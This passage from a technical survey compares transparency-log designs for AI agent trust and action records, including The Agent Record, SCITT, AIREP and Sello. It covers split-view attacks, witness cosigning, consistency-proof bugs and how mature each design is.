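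A recent timestamp doesn't prevent equivocation, because an issuer can sign two different scores for the same second. Hood says the protocol cannot stop a compromised issuer and suggests logging the scores or comparing several issuers. Version 02 of the log protocol has no event type for scores, so someone would first have to define one. Comparing issuers is also of limited use because Hood lets each use its own formula, so two honest issuers may disagree.

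### A registry with witnesses

The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) includes more of the safeguards than any other design for AI agents examined here. Its registry keeps a separate append-only log for each agent, which contains changes to the agent's keys, including revocations, and hashes of other agents' statements about it. If someone disputes or withdraws a statement, the registry adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. The registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes and must give consistency proofs to anyone who asks. Witnesses check these proofs before they cosign a checkpoint, and publish their signatures where the registry cannot alter them.

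An agent that checks a record must reach one of four verdicts under the rules in *The Agent Record*:

- **Witnessed:** all proofs are correct, and a witness chosen by the agent has confirmed that the log extends an earlier version.
- **Consistent but unwitnessed:** all proofs are correct under a registry key that the agent obtained separately, but no chosen witness has signed.
- **Unanchored:** all proofs are correct, but every key came from the record itself.
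- **Diverged:** a proof failed, a key was wrong, or a witness refused to sign.

The "unanchored" verdict guards against an attacker who creates a new key pair, signs an invented history and supplies the public key with it, so that every signature is valid. Two outside reviewers examined the project's verification software within one day, and each found a case in which it accepted a key supplied this way.

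The project later found a subtler mistake itself. To check a proof, the software repeatedly halves the tree's size. In some programming languages, the operation it used keeps only the last 32 bits of a number, so a size of 2³² + 1 becomes 1. The loop then ends before the step that connects the old root to the new one, and a forged proof passes. A dishonest registry could claim four billion entries, though one with 600 agents is unlikely to reach that size. The project now requires whole-number division and publishes its failed test cases so that other developers can avoid the same errors.

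One of three remaining weaknesses is that the best verdict requires only one witness. If agents A and B choose different witnesses, both agents can therefore give a split view the verdict "witnessed", even if both witnesses are honest.

The witness's signature also doesn't cover a time. The registry supplies the date of each checkpoint, so it could sign yesterday's root hash again with today's date, and yesterday's cosignature would still match. Agent B would then miss anything recorded since, including a revocation. C2SP's cosignatures prevent this by including the witness's own time. Because each agent has a separate log, B can read the whole log to find the last entry, but B has to trust the registry's date.

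Finally, a witness's refusal is unsigned, yet it is enough for a verdict of "diverged". Someone who could send a verifier a false refusal could make an honest registry look dishonest.

### What the SCITT standard requires

Several of these designs build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), the IETF's architecture for logs of signed statements. Hood correctly cites it as RFC 9943, which Birkholz and colleagues published in June 2026. The 1F916 project mistakenly cites it as RFC 9902, which describes a data model for network routing, according to the catalogue *Internet Documents*.

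SCITT is the only one of the seven designs that is an approved internet standard. Birkholz and colleagues require a log to provide inclusion proofs but make consistency proofs optional. They also require that a log never fork, but let each operator choose how to ensure this, for example with trusted hardware or a group of computers that must agree. An operator can follow the standard without any witnesses, so an agent can infer little about its protection against a split view from knowing that a system is built on SCITT.

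The standard was written for software supply chains, and applying it to trust data would raise further problems. An issuer can register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues warn against accepting a statement without a receipt from a trusted log. As with Certificate Transparency, this rule helps against "verified" statements that are missing from the log, but not against missing "revoked" statements.

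The log may also list statements in a different order than the issuer signed them. Suppose the authority revokes the laptop shop on Friday and restores it on Monday, but Monday's statement enters the log first. A reader who relies on the last entry would then wrongly conclude that the shop is still revoked. A trust authority would need to number its statements about each shop to show their order.

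A third problem is the theft of a log's signing key. Birkholz and colleagues let the operator roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. This removes the thief's entries, but a dishonest operator could invent a theft to remove an embarrassing entry. Witnesses and monitors should therefore keep the old checkpoints, and the operator should have to account for every entry it removes.

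Two other features of SCITT would suit a trust authority. The operator must record its rules for accepting statements in the log, so it can't quietly change them. An issuer can also register the same statement in several logs, and an agent that required receipts from two independent operators would be harder to deceive than one that relied on a log run by the authority.

### Records of what AI agents do

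Two other designs record the actions of AI agents instead of the status of shops, but they have the same problem of holding the record-keeper accountable.

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes signed records of decisions by AI systems, such as whether to release a text or block an action. Separate records cover the decision, the instruction that followed, the action taken and the effect that someone observed. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. Abak defines three levels of assurance:

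| Level | What the verifier has established |
|---|---|
| Core | the record has the right structure and its hash is correct |
| Authenticated | its signature also comes from a key the verifier accepts |
| Witnessed | an independent witness has also signed the chain's latest hash, its length and the time |

If a trust authority kept such a chain, it couldn't remove entries that a witness had confirmed without contradicting that witness. But it could start a second chain under another identifier and show it to someone else. None of the three levels prevents this, so agents would need another safeguard, such as a shared log, to discover the second chain.

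AIREP handles stolen keys differently from #trstd. The verifier's operator keeps its own list of accepted keys, and any record signed with a revoked key drops to Core, whatever date it carries. Because an authority under AIREP doesn't control this list, it can't invalidate agent B's answers by giving B a key set with a key missing, as a #trstd authority could. But the operator has to find out for itself when someone has stolen a key.

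Abak also distinguishes a check that failed from one the verifier couldn't carry out. Agents that use trust data should do the same, since a false proof and an unreachable log call for very different responses.

Sello, Figuera's protocol for encrypted receipts, lets the services that an agent calls sign the record. Figuera found that most earlier designs leave the signing to the agent or its operator, which is like letting a company audit itself. By the same argument, the #trstd authority shouldn't be the only party to record its answers. The companies that run shopping agents receive these answers and could log them independently.

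Figuera requires a log with witnesses but uses Rekor as the reference log, so Sello's protection against a split view depends on Sigstore's progress in adding witnesses to Rekor. Sello uses the log's time, not the time written in the receipt, to decide whether a receipt predates the theft of a service's key, so a thief can't make new receipts look old. But the protocol can't reveal an action if no service issued a receipt for it, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue any.

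### The designs side by side

The comparison uses version 02 of AGTP's log protocol and the version of its trust specification from October 2026.

| Design | New statuses logged | Withdrawals logged | Consistency proofs | Independent witnesses | Latest status provable | What the agent must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #trstd | planned | planned | no | no | no | signature, expiry, page and purpose |
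| ANS v2 | yes, for identity | yes | yes | no, a public ledger instead | no | the log only for Gold |
| AGTP | if the platform chooses the log | if the platform chooses the log | yes | postponed | no | the registration's log entry, if there is one |
| *The Agent Record* | yes | yes | yes | yes, but one is enough | only as of the registry's own date | a witness's signature for the best verdict |
| SCITT | if the issuer registers them | recommended | optional | optional | depends on the log | at least one receipt |
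| AIREP | in a chain of records | in the verifier's own key list | the chain serves this purpose | only for the top level | up to the witnessed record | depends on the level |
| Sello | receipts for actions only | not covered | depends on the log | required | not covered | the owner checks afterwards |

The designs are also at different stages of development. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. The drafts for ANS, AGTP and *The Agent Record* are individual proposals with no status as standards. The ANS draft expired on 15 October 2026, but in November Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still described the specifications as drafts under active development and offered software for running the registry and its log locally.

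| Design | Stage in 2026 | What users must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| #trstd | service in production, log postponed | that the authority tells everyone the same thing |
| ANS v2 | expired draft with working software | that the registration authority and the log's operator don't collude |
| AGTP | drafts by one author, who says that servers already use parts of the design | the platform, which both issues and logs |
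| *The Agent Record* | draft with a running registry, no independent implementation by August | the registry's dates and the chosen witness |
| SCITT | approved standard, for others to build on | the log's operator, unless it adds witnesses |
| AIREP | experimental software by one researcher | that the records are true and there is no second chain |
| Sello | research proposal | that services issue honest receipts and the log has reliable witnesses |

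Even the designs with working software have had little independent testing. Abak reports that outside developers built a program that produces AIREP records and another that checks them, but for different versions of the protocol. So nobody has shown that two independently written programs can exchange records under the same version. The 1F916 project has set a similar test, in which two outside teams must write verifiers from the specification alone and reach the same verdicts on the same records. By August 2026 no outside team had written a verifier.
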